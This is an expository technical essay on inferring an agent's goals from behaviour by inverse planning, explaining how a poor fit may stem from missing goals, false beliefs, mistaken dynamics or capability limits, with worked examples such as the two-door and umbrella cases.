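# Locating the source of a poor behavioural fit in an agent's goals, beliefs or capabilities

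## Inferring goals from behaviour, and what a poor fit means

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Psychologists study how people infer one another's goals by watching, and engineers build goal inference into robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations. Much of the formal work uses inverse planning, in which the observer predicts how the agent would act under each possible goal and favours the goals for which the predicted actions match what the agent did.

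The observer starts with a list of possible goals, the candidate set, but sometimes the agent does something that no goal on the list predicts. To predict an action from a goal, the observer also has to assume what the agent believes about its surroundings and the effects of its actions, and how well it can plan and move. A mistake in any of these assumptions can make the prediction wrong, just as a mistake about the goal can, so the list isn't necessarily too short. A misfit is a difference between behaviour and predictions that is larger than chance would produce. An attribution is the judgement that the misfit comes from one part of the model and not another.

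### From a goal to an action and back

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the engineering version of the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome and formally represents a goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum introduced psychology's version in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) and developed it more fully in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). The later paper explains the name by comparison with vision, which recovers a scene from an image and so reverses the process of computer graphics. Someone watching an agent likewise reverses planning by recovering the goal from the actions.

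To run a planner backwards, the observer first needs a forward model of how the agent gets from wanting something to doing it. The model includes a goal, written as a reward function R, and a state belief, which is the agent's picture of the current situation, such as where objects are and which doors are locked. It also includes an internal dynamics model, which is the agent's picture of how its actions change things. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) separate this from the real dynamics because people can be consistently wrong about what their own actions do. The planner uses the goal, state belief and internal dynamics to calculate a value for each available action. The agent then executes the selected action, and execution can fail, as when a hand slips or a door sticks.

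For an agent that is sure it is in state s, the planner's value for action a is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the agent's internal dynamics model assigns to s′, V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. In the simplest treatment, an agent that is unsure of its state averages these values over the states it thinks possible. The formula doesn't include the real dynamics, which affect only what happens once the agent has chosen an action.

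Real agents do not always take the action with the highest value, so most models add some noise through the softmax rule:

P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on β times the difference in their values. At β = 2 and a difference of 1, for example, the agent picks the better action 88% of the time. Doubling every value and halving β therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a value of β has no meaning without a fixed scale for the rewards.

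The softmax rule is also called Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the three most common assumptions about how behaviour relates to reward, and add that the true relation in humans is much more complex than any of the three. The rule is still used, for example in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), with costs in place of values.

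With the forward model in hand, Bayes' rule does the inversion:

P(g | actions) = P(actions | g) × P(g) / Σ P(actions | g′) × P(g′)

P(g) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to goal g before watching. P(actions | g) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would take the recorded actions. The denominator sums over all the candidate goals, and the whole formula gives the posterior.

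The method works well where its assumptions hold, and it can recover beliefs along with goals. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people animations of a player who collects keys, some of them hidden in boxes, to reach one of four gems. Unlike the viewers, the player knew what was in the boxes. When a player who needed a blue key walked past box 1, viewers concluded that the player did not believe it held a blue key. The inverse-planning model produced the same inference. Across all the scenarios, its ratings correlated with the viewers' at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. For a cruder model, in which players simply move closer to whatever they want, the correlation for goals was 0.17.

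### Why the posterior cannot show a misfit

The denominator in Bayes' rule makes the posterior sum to one over the candidate set. If every candidate explains the behaviour badly, the division scales up all the tiny likelihoods, and the least bad candidate can end up with a probability close to one. With a single candidate, the posterior is exactly one whatever the agent does. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without ever considering whether any of them is. Keeping track of uncertainty does not help, because the posterior only represents uncertainty about which of the listed candidates is correct.

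More data does not help either. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain that when the truth lies outside the candidates, the posterior tends to concentrate on those closest to the data as measured by likelihood, which may not be close in the respects the observer cares about. A long record can therefore make an observer more confident in a wrong goal. Adding a "none of the above" candidate is also difficult, because it needs its own likelihood, and it is hard to say how probable the data would be under a hypothesis nobody has specified. Gelman and Shalizi warn that including it would in general alter the posterior substantially.

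Recent systems share this limitation. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, use a language model to estimate how likely each action is under each combination of goal and belief, then select the combination with the highest accumulated likelihood. On questions about people searching a household for objects, the system reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for humans. Selecting the best available hypothesis is appropriate for these questions because they supply the hypotheses, but outside a test, the observed actions may be very unlikely under even the best one.

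The observer needs to compare the model with the data without relying on comparisons between rival candidate goals, and usually does this with a posterior predictive check. The observer draws a goal from the posterior, simulates an agent with that goal, and repeats this to produce many simulated records, each the same size as the real one. If some summary of the real record, such as how often the agent turned left, falls far outside the range of the simulated ones, the fitted model does not produce behaviour of this kind.

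Such a check can show that a model is flawed even when no better theory is available. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of Newtonian physics, which around 1900 clearly had problems with the orbit of Mercury and much else, before anyone had relativity to replace it. However, the check tests the model as a whole, so when a simulation built from goals, beliefs, planner and execution fails, the failure does not show which of them is wrong.

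### Two doors

A small example shows how little an observer can conclude from the numbers alone. An agent faces two doors, with an apple behind the right one and a banana behind the left. It opens one door per trial for 20 trials. The experimenter hands over the contents of the opened doors only at the end, so nothing the agent receives during the trials can correct a mistake. The observer considers only one candidate goal, the apple, with a value of 1 for the apple and 0 for the banana. The observer also assumes that the agent knows where the fruit is, can steer and can open both doors, and sets β to 2.

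Under the softmax rule, the agent should then open the left door with probability 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.1192. That is two or three times in 20 trials, but the agent opens it 17 times.

The natural measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded sequence of choices. It is never above zero, and higher values mean a better fit. Here it is 17 × ln 0.1192 + 3 × ln 0.8808 = −36.5. The model also fails a posterior predictive check, because fewer than one simulated record in a trillion would contain 17 or more left doors, but the posterior on the apple is still exactly one.

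Suppose the observer adds a second candidate, an agent that values the apple at 2. This agent should go left even more rarely, and its log-likelihood is −68.4. Both candidates explain the behaviour very poorly, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other, so it gives the first, which values the apple less, a probability within a ten-trillionth of one.

At least four changes to the model would repair the fit. The agent may want the banana, in which case the values swap and the left door gets a probability of 88%. It may want the apple and think that the apple is on the left. It may know where the apple is but think its steering is reversed, so that it steers left to reach the right door. (This explanation also assumes that the agent does not notice which door it has reached.) Finally, the right door may be stiff. The agent always tries it first, gets it open on only 12% of attempts,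 and takes the left door otherwise. The observer records only which door opens, and so mostly records the left one.

| Explanation | Part of the model that changes | Chance of the left door | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: wants the apple | none | 12% | −36.5 |
| Wants the banana | goal | 88% | −8.5 |
| Thinks the apple is on the left | state belief | 88% | −8.5 |
| Thinks its steering is reversed | internal dynamics model | 88% | −8.5 |
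| Can seldom open the right door | execution | 88% | −8.5 |
| Chooses at random | β = 0 | 50% | −13.9 |

Each repair makes the record more than a trillion times as probable as the original model did. Each also leaves little room for a better fit, since even a model tuned exactly to the observed rate of 85% would score about −8.5. Because the four likelihoods are equal, Bayes' rule leaves an observer's initial probabilities for the four explanations unchanged. More trials of the same kind would not change that, so separating the explanations requires a different experiment or some other kind of evidence.

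### Noise as a false repair

The last row of the table shows that pure random choice raises the log-likelihood from −36.5 to −13.9, four fifths of the improvement that the real repairs achieve, without explaining why the agent goes left. An observer who keeps the apple as the only goal and fits β to the data will get β = 0, because the softmax rule cannot give the less valuable door a probability above one half. This removes most of the measured misfit, but the agent's behaviour is quite regular, and the resulting prediction of 10 left doors in the next 20 trials would be badly off.

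In an AI Alignment Forum post on proposals to have machines learn human values by this method, Steinhardt and Evans show how the noise term can distort an estimate over time. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and she leaves it until the last possible day. Their first model assumes that she plans optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. After she has waited six days, the model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she completes it, the estimate of how much she cares jumps back to about where it started, because the model now attributes the whole sequence to noise. The nine days of observation therefore provide almost no information about her goal. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, the human tendency to give immediate costs too much weight, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

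A falling β can still be a useful warning. Bobu and colleagues estimate β together with the goal and treat a low β under every candidate goal as a sign that the set of candidates is inadequate. In their illustration, a robot arm learns how to move a cup by watching demonstrations, and its candidate goals concern efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table gives the right goal and the highest β. A real person's shakier version gives the right goal and a somewhat lower β. But when a flawless demonstration keeps the cup away from the person's body, which is not among the candidate goals, the posterior spreads out over all the goals at the lowest values of β. The robot therefore interprets a purposeful movement as aimless.

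Bobu and colleagues interpret the low β as evidence of a missing goal, which is correct in their set-up because they left the goal out themselves. In the two-door example, β would also be low if the agent wanted the apple but had the doors mixed up. The method can also fail to detect a missing goal. Bobu and colleagues concede that when a listed goal explains the input fairly well, the robot may mistake a goal outside its list for slight noise.

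### Four sources of a misfit

The repairs in the table stand for four general sources of misfit.

A goal is missing when the agent's true goal is not in the candidate set. This is a common risk because candidate sets are usually small. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) reports that Bayesian methods of this kind typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones, whereas its method represents candidate goals as open-ended computer programs. A richer set lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Baker and colleagues (2009) showed that a larger set can improve the fit when they compared models of how agents move through mazes. A model that allowed one fixed goal per path could explain a detour only by treating the agent as noisy, with a low β. Its log-likelihood for the paths in their third experiment was −457.2, compared with −236.5 for a model that let the agent visit a subgoal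 on the way.

A false state belief is a mistake about how things are. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the walker has full knowledge will infer that the walker wanted something else, such as a stroll, when they only wanted a drink.

A false dynamics belief is a mistake about what one's actions do. Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, with familiar results such as hitting a tennis ball into the net. Such behaviour can be close to optimal under the person's internal dynamics model and still look clumsy or perverse to anyone who judges it by the real dynamics.

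A capability limit restricts how well an agent can plan, compute or carry out an action, whatever it wants and believes. The stiff door is one example, and forgetting is another. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a program that watches someone's keystrokes, sees them repeatedly reset forgotten passwords, and infers that resetting passwords is their goal. They also note that an observer who wrongly assumes an agent can do something may conclude that the agent places a high value on not doing it.

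A single act can have several of these explanations. Another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples is a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may believe that it works, which is a false dynamics belief. They may have mistaken it for a different pill, which is a false state belief. Or they may want the side effects, a goal the observer had not considered.

An observer's interpretation of behaviour depends heavily on which parts of the model were free to vary. An error in a fixed part distorts the estimates of the free parts, often producing a strange goal or a low β. Baker and colleagues (2009) gave their models the agent's costs and the true effects of its movements, and assumed that the agent could see the whole maze, so only the goal and the noise could vary. Ying and colleagues also infer beliefs, but they assume that the player's knowledge is complete and accurate,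 which rules out false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues infer a person's internal model of the dynamics, but their method learns it from tasks whose goals the observer already knows.

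## Why several explanations fit the same behaviour

An observer can estimate some parts of the model by holding the others fixed, but the behaviour does not show which parts to hold fixed. Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because a prediction follows only from a hypothesis combined with others about the instruments and the circumstances. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of these hypotheses is wrong, but not which one.

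Astronomers faced this problem twice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's law of gravity and supposed an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Some also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but this time the error was in Newton's law. Duhem thought that logic could not settle such cases and that physicists had to rely on good sense.

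Researchers studying goal inference have worked out how widely explanations of the same behaviour can vary and which assumptions narrow the range. Their results cover cases from an observer who assumes nothing about how the agent plans to one who already knows the agent's goal.

### Any goal fits with a suitable planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) assumes an observer who knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every state. The observer does not know the reward function R or the planner p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. Apart from the goal, every source of misfit belongs to the planner, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and poor planning. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) is the observed policy.

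Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and returns the observed policy. Without an assumption about the planner, then, even complete knowledge of the behaviour rules out no goal at all. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three compatible pairs that they call degenerate:

- An indifferent planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. This agent wants nothing.
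- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else. This agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does.
- An anti-rational planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. This agent always does what it least wants to do.

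The third pair is an example of a general result. An agent's behaviour stays the same if we reverse the sign of its reward and also give it an anti-rational planner, which pursues the opposite of its reward. For example, a chess player who loses every game may want to win but choose bad moves, or may be losing on purpose. The softmax rule allows the same reversal in a one-step choice, because changing the sign of both β and the values leaves their product unchanged. The rule excludes anti-rational agents only because observers require β to be zero or more.

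When several hypotheses fit the data, the usual approach is to prefer the simplest. This does not help if complexity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given planner-reward pair. Given a program for the simplest compatible pair, one short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward and so produces the policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into a planner that ignores its reward, or into a reward for following the policy. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes little code, so the true pair and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

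The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, which would make a preference for simplicity misleading. They think so mainly because a sensible pair has to specify the size of every human bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the tie in complexity is already enough to make the remedy fail.

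All compatible pairs predict the same actions in every state, so an observer who only wants to predict this agent doesn't need to know which pair is correct. The difference matters when someone acts on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, if any reward function is possible, then whatever a helper does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

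To exclude the degenerate pairs, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Requiring the agent's behaviour to depend on its goal excludes the indifferent planner, and requiring the agent to do better than chance by its own standards excludes the anti-rational planner. Limiting rewards to a few features of outcomes usually excludes the greedy pair. None of these assumptions comes from observation alone. People often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions. They consider softmax noise too strong an assumption, because human errors are systematic, and simplicity too weak. They hope to find an assumption in between.

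### Beliefs and values trade off

Suppose the observer grants that the agent is rational and maximises expected value. An agent that gives state s the probability P(s), and values action a in that state at U(s, a), expects Σ P(s) U(s, a) from the action. Now take any other probabilities P′ that are above zero wherever P is. Then

Σ P(s) U(s, a) = Σ P′(s) × [P(s) U(s, a) / P′(s)]

The right-hand side describes a second agent with beliefs P′ and the values in the square brackets. It assigns every action the same expected value as the first agent does, so it makes the same choices, even with softmax noise added.

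For example, someone going out can carry an umbrella, which is useful only in rain, or sunglasses, which are useful only if it stays dry.

| | Chance of rain | Value of umbrella in rain | Value of sunglasses if dry | Expected value of umbrella | Expected value of sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Second person | 0.5 | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | 1.6 |

One person thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. Another thinks rain is as likely as not but minds getting wet less. Both carry an umbrella, and for both, the expected value of carrying it exceeds that of leaving it at home by the same amount.

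The trade-off is exact only if the value of a thing may depend on the state in which the agent gets it. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and values from an agent's choices by treating a prize as worth the same in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane objected in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the same choices can satisfy this condition in more than one way. In a simplified version of their currency example, a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between a bet that pays one dollar at the first rate and a bet that pays one dollar at the second. If a dollar is worth the same to the agent either way, the agent must think the two rates equally likely. But the bets also pay 100 yen and 200 yen respectively, so if a yen is worth the same either way, the agent must think the first rate twice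 as likely as the second. The belief an observer infers therefore depends on which currency the observer assumes has a constant value.

Edi Karni and co-authors looked for additional data that would identify people's beliefs, such as the choices people make when they are told the probabilities. In the umbrella case, suppose a forecaster tells both people that the chance of rain is 0.2. The first still takes the umbrella, but the second switches to the sunglasses, now expecting 2.56 from them and only 0.8 from the umbrella. The method still requires an assumption about people's beliefs, namely that they accept the stated probability.

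### Rewards in a sequence of choices

Knowing the agent's beliefs would not be enough either, once actions have delayed effects. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an observer who knows the dynamics, the discount factor γ and the rationality parameter β, and who has watched long enough to know the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The agent plans ahead and gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which leads it to follow the softmax rule. The rewards that would produce this behaviour are exactly those of the form

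R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V can be any function that gives a number to each state. A simple count shows why so much freedom remains. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

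Using this freedom to change a reward is known as reward shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that it cannot affect behaviour. Shaping adds a number Φ(s), chosen freely for each state, to the reward for every action taken in state s, and subtracts the discounted average of Φ over the states that the action leads to. The amount subtracted for reaching each later state cancels the amount added when the agent acts there, so the total value of every action in s rises by the same amount, Φ(s). The softmax rule depends only on differences between action values, so the agent's choices stay the same.

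Suppose a man often passes through a café, the potential Φ is 3 for the café and zero everywhere else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Walking in lowers his reward by 2.7, and walking out on the next step raises it by 3, which is worth 2.7 at the moment he walks in. The two changes cancel, so an observer cannot tell a man who does not care about the café from one who dislikes going in and enjoys coming out.

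The difference appears when the dynamics change. If the observer has recorded the 2.7 as a cost of going through a certain door, and that door now opens onto a library, the cost remains but the later gain is gone, so the observer will wrongly predict that the man avoids the door.

The formula does not require T to be the real dynamics. If rewards are unrestricted, an observer can insert any internal dynamics model the agent might have, accurate or mistaken, and still find rewards that reproduce the behaviour exactly. The tie between the banana and reversed-steering explanations in the two-door example is a small case of this.

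One standard way to remove the freedom is to assume the reward for one action in each state. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacement, whose cost the researcher already knows. The observed choices show how much better or worse each other action is than replacement, and the remaining rewards follow. Kang describes this step as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it far from innocuous. A wrong assumed reward does not worsen the fit, as Kang's description implies, but it can spoil predictions for a changed environment, which Rawat and Rust want to make. They point out that using the logarithm of the action probabilities as the reward always fits the behaviour perfectly. This amounts to setting V to zero in the formula,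 and closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy agent, which is rewarded for doing whatever it does.

Another way to narrow down the explanations is to watch the agent in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that observing it in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, or different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann say that more environments need not help. The results are consistent because Cao and colleagues assume the planner is known and Armstrong and Mindermann do not.

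### Recovering beliefs as well as rewards

Economists often want to know how people would behave under a new tax or price, so what people believe matters to them in practice. Rawat and Rust review economists' methods alongside those of machine learning. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, they count 321 unknowns, including the agent's beliefs about what its actions do, while the behaviour provides 20 independent numbers.

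Most studies resolve this ambiguity by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. The researcher can then estimate those probabilities from records of what followed each action. If the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are in fact false, their effects will usually appear in the estimated rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that methods that avoid estimating the dynamics still make this assumption. These methods use the observed transitions directly, and so implicitly treat them as what the agent expected.

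The reverse approach fixes the reward and solves for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The study assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With this assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could estimate how servers thought the direction of each serve affected their chances. They attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. This is reasonable, since few professionals want to lose, but it depends on the fixed reward. If some players also wanted to save their energy, the model would have to represent that wish as a belief.

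Capability is even harder to identify as the source of a poor fit. Rawat and Rust report that there is relatively little work on whether people who settle for less than the best do so because they cannot optimise or because their beliefs are irrational.

The review describes field experiments in which models fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. Such a success supports the assumptions about rewards, beliefs and planning, but only as a group, as Duhem would have expected. Some predictions are also the same under every reward that fits the data, so an observer who needs only those predictions can leave the source of the behaviour undecided.

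### Comparing trajectories

A different kind of data can separate goals from some false beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study people who compare two short stretches of a robot's behaviour and say which they prefer, a common way of teaching AI systems what people want. To learn a reward function from these answers, the observer needs a choice model, which scores each stretch on the assumption that people tend to choose the one with the higher score.

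In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly, and each step carries a small penalty. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. They therefore prefer a stretch of the robot's path that heads for the left edge. An existing model, the cumulative advantage, scores a stretch by how far each action fell short of the best one available. An observer who applies this model with the true dynamics infers a large reward at the left edge to explain the preference, and so mistakes the person's false belief for a goal.

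An older model, the partial return, just adds up the rewards within the stretch, and so leaves no room for beliefs about what comes next. Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return, which adds one more term to that sum:

score = Σ R(s, a) + V(final state)

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow from the state where the stretch ends, and it may be wrong. A high V at the left edge explains the preference without changing the reward function, which is already correct.

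In a test of the idea, two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, but one of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from either person's choices, although it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing stretches that end in the same state sped up the learning, because V then cancels out.

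Comparisons can do this because they contain information that actions lack. An agent chooses only among the actions available in its current state, whereas a person can compare stretches that start in different states. Shaping the reward and adjusting V to match adds Φ of the starting state to a stretch's score. This can change which of two stretches scores higher only if they start in different states.

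The separation still depends on the choice model. The simulated people chose by exactly the rule that the method assumed. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people instead judge by cumulative advantage, with false beliefs about the dynamics, none of the three models reliably recovers the goal. V is also only one number per state, so it can show that someone expects good things at the left edge, but not whether they think the grid wraps around or has a hidden passage.

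### Assuming that beliefs are mostly true

Rational expectations is a strict version of the principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson defended for a different purpose. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a completely unfamiliar language. Which sentences a speaker accepts depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter seems to need each to work out the other. Davidson proposed that the interpreter assume the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and solve for the meanings. He thought this assumption was necessary because a mistake is intelligible only against a background of true belief. An observer of behaviour can likewise assume that the agent's beliefs are mostly true and solve for its goals.

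*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes more generous assumptions than that, and still finds limits on predicting what an AI system will do in a new environment. It assumes that the system acts as if guided by a causal model of the world and plans perfectly, choosing whatever maximises expected utility according to that model. It also assumes that the goal is known, because the observer can see the utility the system obtains. Finally, it assumes that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs, as represented by the model, give the correct probabilities for the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment.

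In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment 1 helps all of these patients and treatment 0 helps half. The system then moves to a clinic where a second drug brings every patient's blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at that level, so the system could believe anything about them. If it believes that treatment 0 would help them all and treatment 1 none, it expects treatment 1 to succeed in 40% of all patients and treatment 0 in 20% + 60% = 80%. Treatment 1's expected advantage is then 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. If it believes the reverse, the advantage is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. This advantage can lie anywhere between these bounds, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

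The bounds are informative when training covered the new condition well. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, and treatment 1 had helped all of them and treatment 0 none, the gap would be at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose treatment 1. But if the observer knows only that the system has been told of some unspecified change, past behaviour does not constrain its choice.

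Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time, each time allowing for one source of misfit. If the system's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, the lower bound in the medical example falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If its real goal is only a close proxy for the measured one, agreeing with it in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good, the lower bound falls to −0.64. If the system cannot tell nearly equal options apart, the observer can rule out a choice only when the gap between the options exceeds some margin.

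Charity is partly justified for a trained system. An agent that learns by trial and error usually needs roughly correct beliefs about the effects of its actions to score well, and Bellot and colleagues give this as a case where grounding may be reasonable. The justification is weaker outside the training environment. The medical system is right about everything it met in training, but two models whose predictions match on all of it can still give different predictions for the second drug, and at least one of them must then be wrong.

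Even within training, a score that depends only on behaviour cannot reward true beliefs more than false beliefs combined with values that lead to the same behaviour. The two people with umbrellas would earn the same score. More varied training makes such a coincidence harder to sustain, because values that compensate for a false belief at one chance of rain will fail to do so at another. Training that scores predictions directly also pushes the beliefs themselves towards accuracy, at least about the data being predicted.

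Charity, the assumption that an agent's beliefs are true, is least safe when the observer has already found a misfit, because misfits are not a random sample of behaviour. Suppose an agent misjudges its situation in 5% of episodes and pursues an unlisted goal in another 1%, and that these episodes, and no others, produce misfits. An observer who assumed the agent's beliefs were true during a misfit, and so blamed its goal, would be wrong five times out of six, even though charity is a good general policy for an agent whose beliefs are true 95% of the time.

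## First checks and tests that separate the explanations

When several explanations for a poor fit match the original record equally well, an observer who can intervene doesn't have to assume one. Changing something and watching what the agent does next can separate them. The experiment is wasted if the mistake is in the observer's own data or model, so it makes sense to check those first, then plan the experiment, and finally check that it changed only what the observer intended.

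### Step 1: rule out the observer's own errors

An apparent misfit may be due to chance. In the two-door example, an agent that fits the original model will open the left door in two of its first three trials about 4% of the time, and so look as if it does not want the apple. An observer who watches 25 such agents should expect to see this about once. Picking out the strangest agent in a group and analysing its record as if it were the only one makes chance look like a misfit. Testing the model on a fresh record from the same agent avoids this problem.

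The computation may also have failed. Few realistic models allow exact calculation, so observers approximate. Bobu and colleagues, for example, cannot sum over every path their robot arm might take, so they compare each demonstration with 1,500 sampled paths. They say the sampling works well in practice but has no theoretical justification. Their method also uses a standard optimisation routine, which can return a bad answer if it starts from a bad guess. Faults like these could make a sensible action look improbable under every goal. Observers can check for them by running the whole procedure on a simulated agent that has a known goal and follows the model exactly. If the fit is still poor, the computation is at fault.

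The observer may also be wrong about the real environment. In the two-door example, the observer can easily check this by looking behind the doors and trying the handles. If an assistant put the fruit behind the wrong doors, an agent that goes left is fetching the apple. If the right door is stiff for everyone, the observer needs to correct their model of the environment. If it opens easily for the observer, it may still be too stiff for the agent, so a capability limit could still explain the behaviour.

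Small errors about the environment can matter. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models of behaviour, an observer who assumes the wrong dynamics or discount factor has no guarantee that the inferred reward favours the same policies as the true one. They expect a small error to leave the inferred policies roughly right, but their proof does not cover that case. The discount factor result surprised them more, because researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily and can struggle to establish afterwards which value the agent used.

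A wrong list of the agent's options is harder to notice. The softmax rule divides by a sum over all the available actions, so what an observer infers from a choice depends on which options the observer thinks the agent rejected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, fuller pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

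When a person does something that is not on the robot's list of their options, the error in the list is obvious. Freedman and colleagues studied errors that are not obvious. In their simulations, a person demonstrates the best route from a limited list of routes across a grid with patches of lava. The robot assumes a different list and infers how the person weighs lava against time. For each kind of error, the researchers generated six random pairs of lists in each of four grids. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot then performs, by the person's true reward, than it would have with the right list.

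| Robot's list | Who has the best route | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the person's list | Both | 0.04 |
| The person's list plus extra routes | Both | −0.04 |
| Overlaps the person's list | Both | −0.001 |
| The person's list plus extra routes | Only the robot | 0.23 |
| Overlaps the person's list | Only the robot | 2.06 |

Regret can be negative because a wrong list sometimes makes the robot more confident of the truth by luck. The median was zero in every row, so most wrong lists did no harm. The high mean in the bottom row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Suppose the person has only two routes available, both poor, and takes the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the person seems to have chosen the worst option deliberately. The robot then wrongly infers that they like lava and long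 walks, when the opposite is true. An observer could easily mistake this error for the discovery of a strange new goal.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options when in doubt, since this makes the disastrous case less likely. That is reasonable advice for limiting damage, but it does not help much with diagnosis, because the peanut error comes from a list that is too long. An observer investigating a misfit should find out which options the agent could see and reach, and if the agent is a person, the simplest way is to ask.

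### Step 2: do not let β absorb the misfit

If the fit is still poor, lowering β would hide the misfit without explaining it, as the two-door example showed. Bobu and colleagues instead use a low fitted β as a warning of misfit. They also tested how well this works when people physically correct a robot arm during a task.

The robot carries a cup, and a person who dislikes how it is moving pushes the arm. The robot works out how the push changes the features it knows about, such as the cup's height above the table. It also works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change. Its estimate of β is then

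β̂ = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

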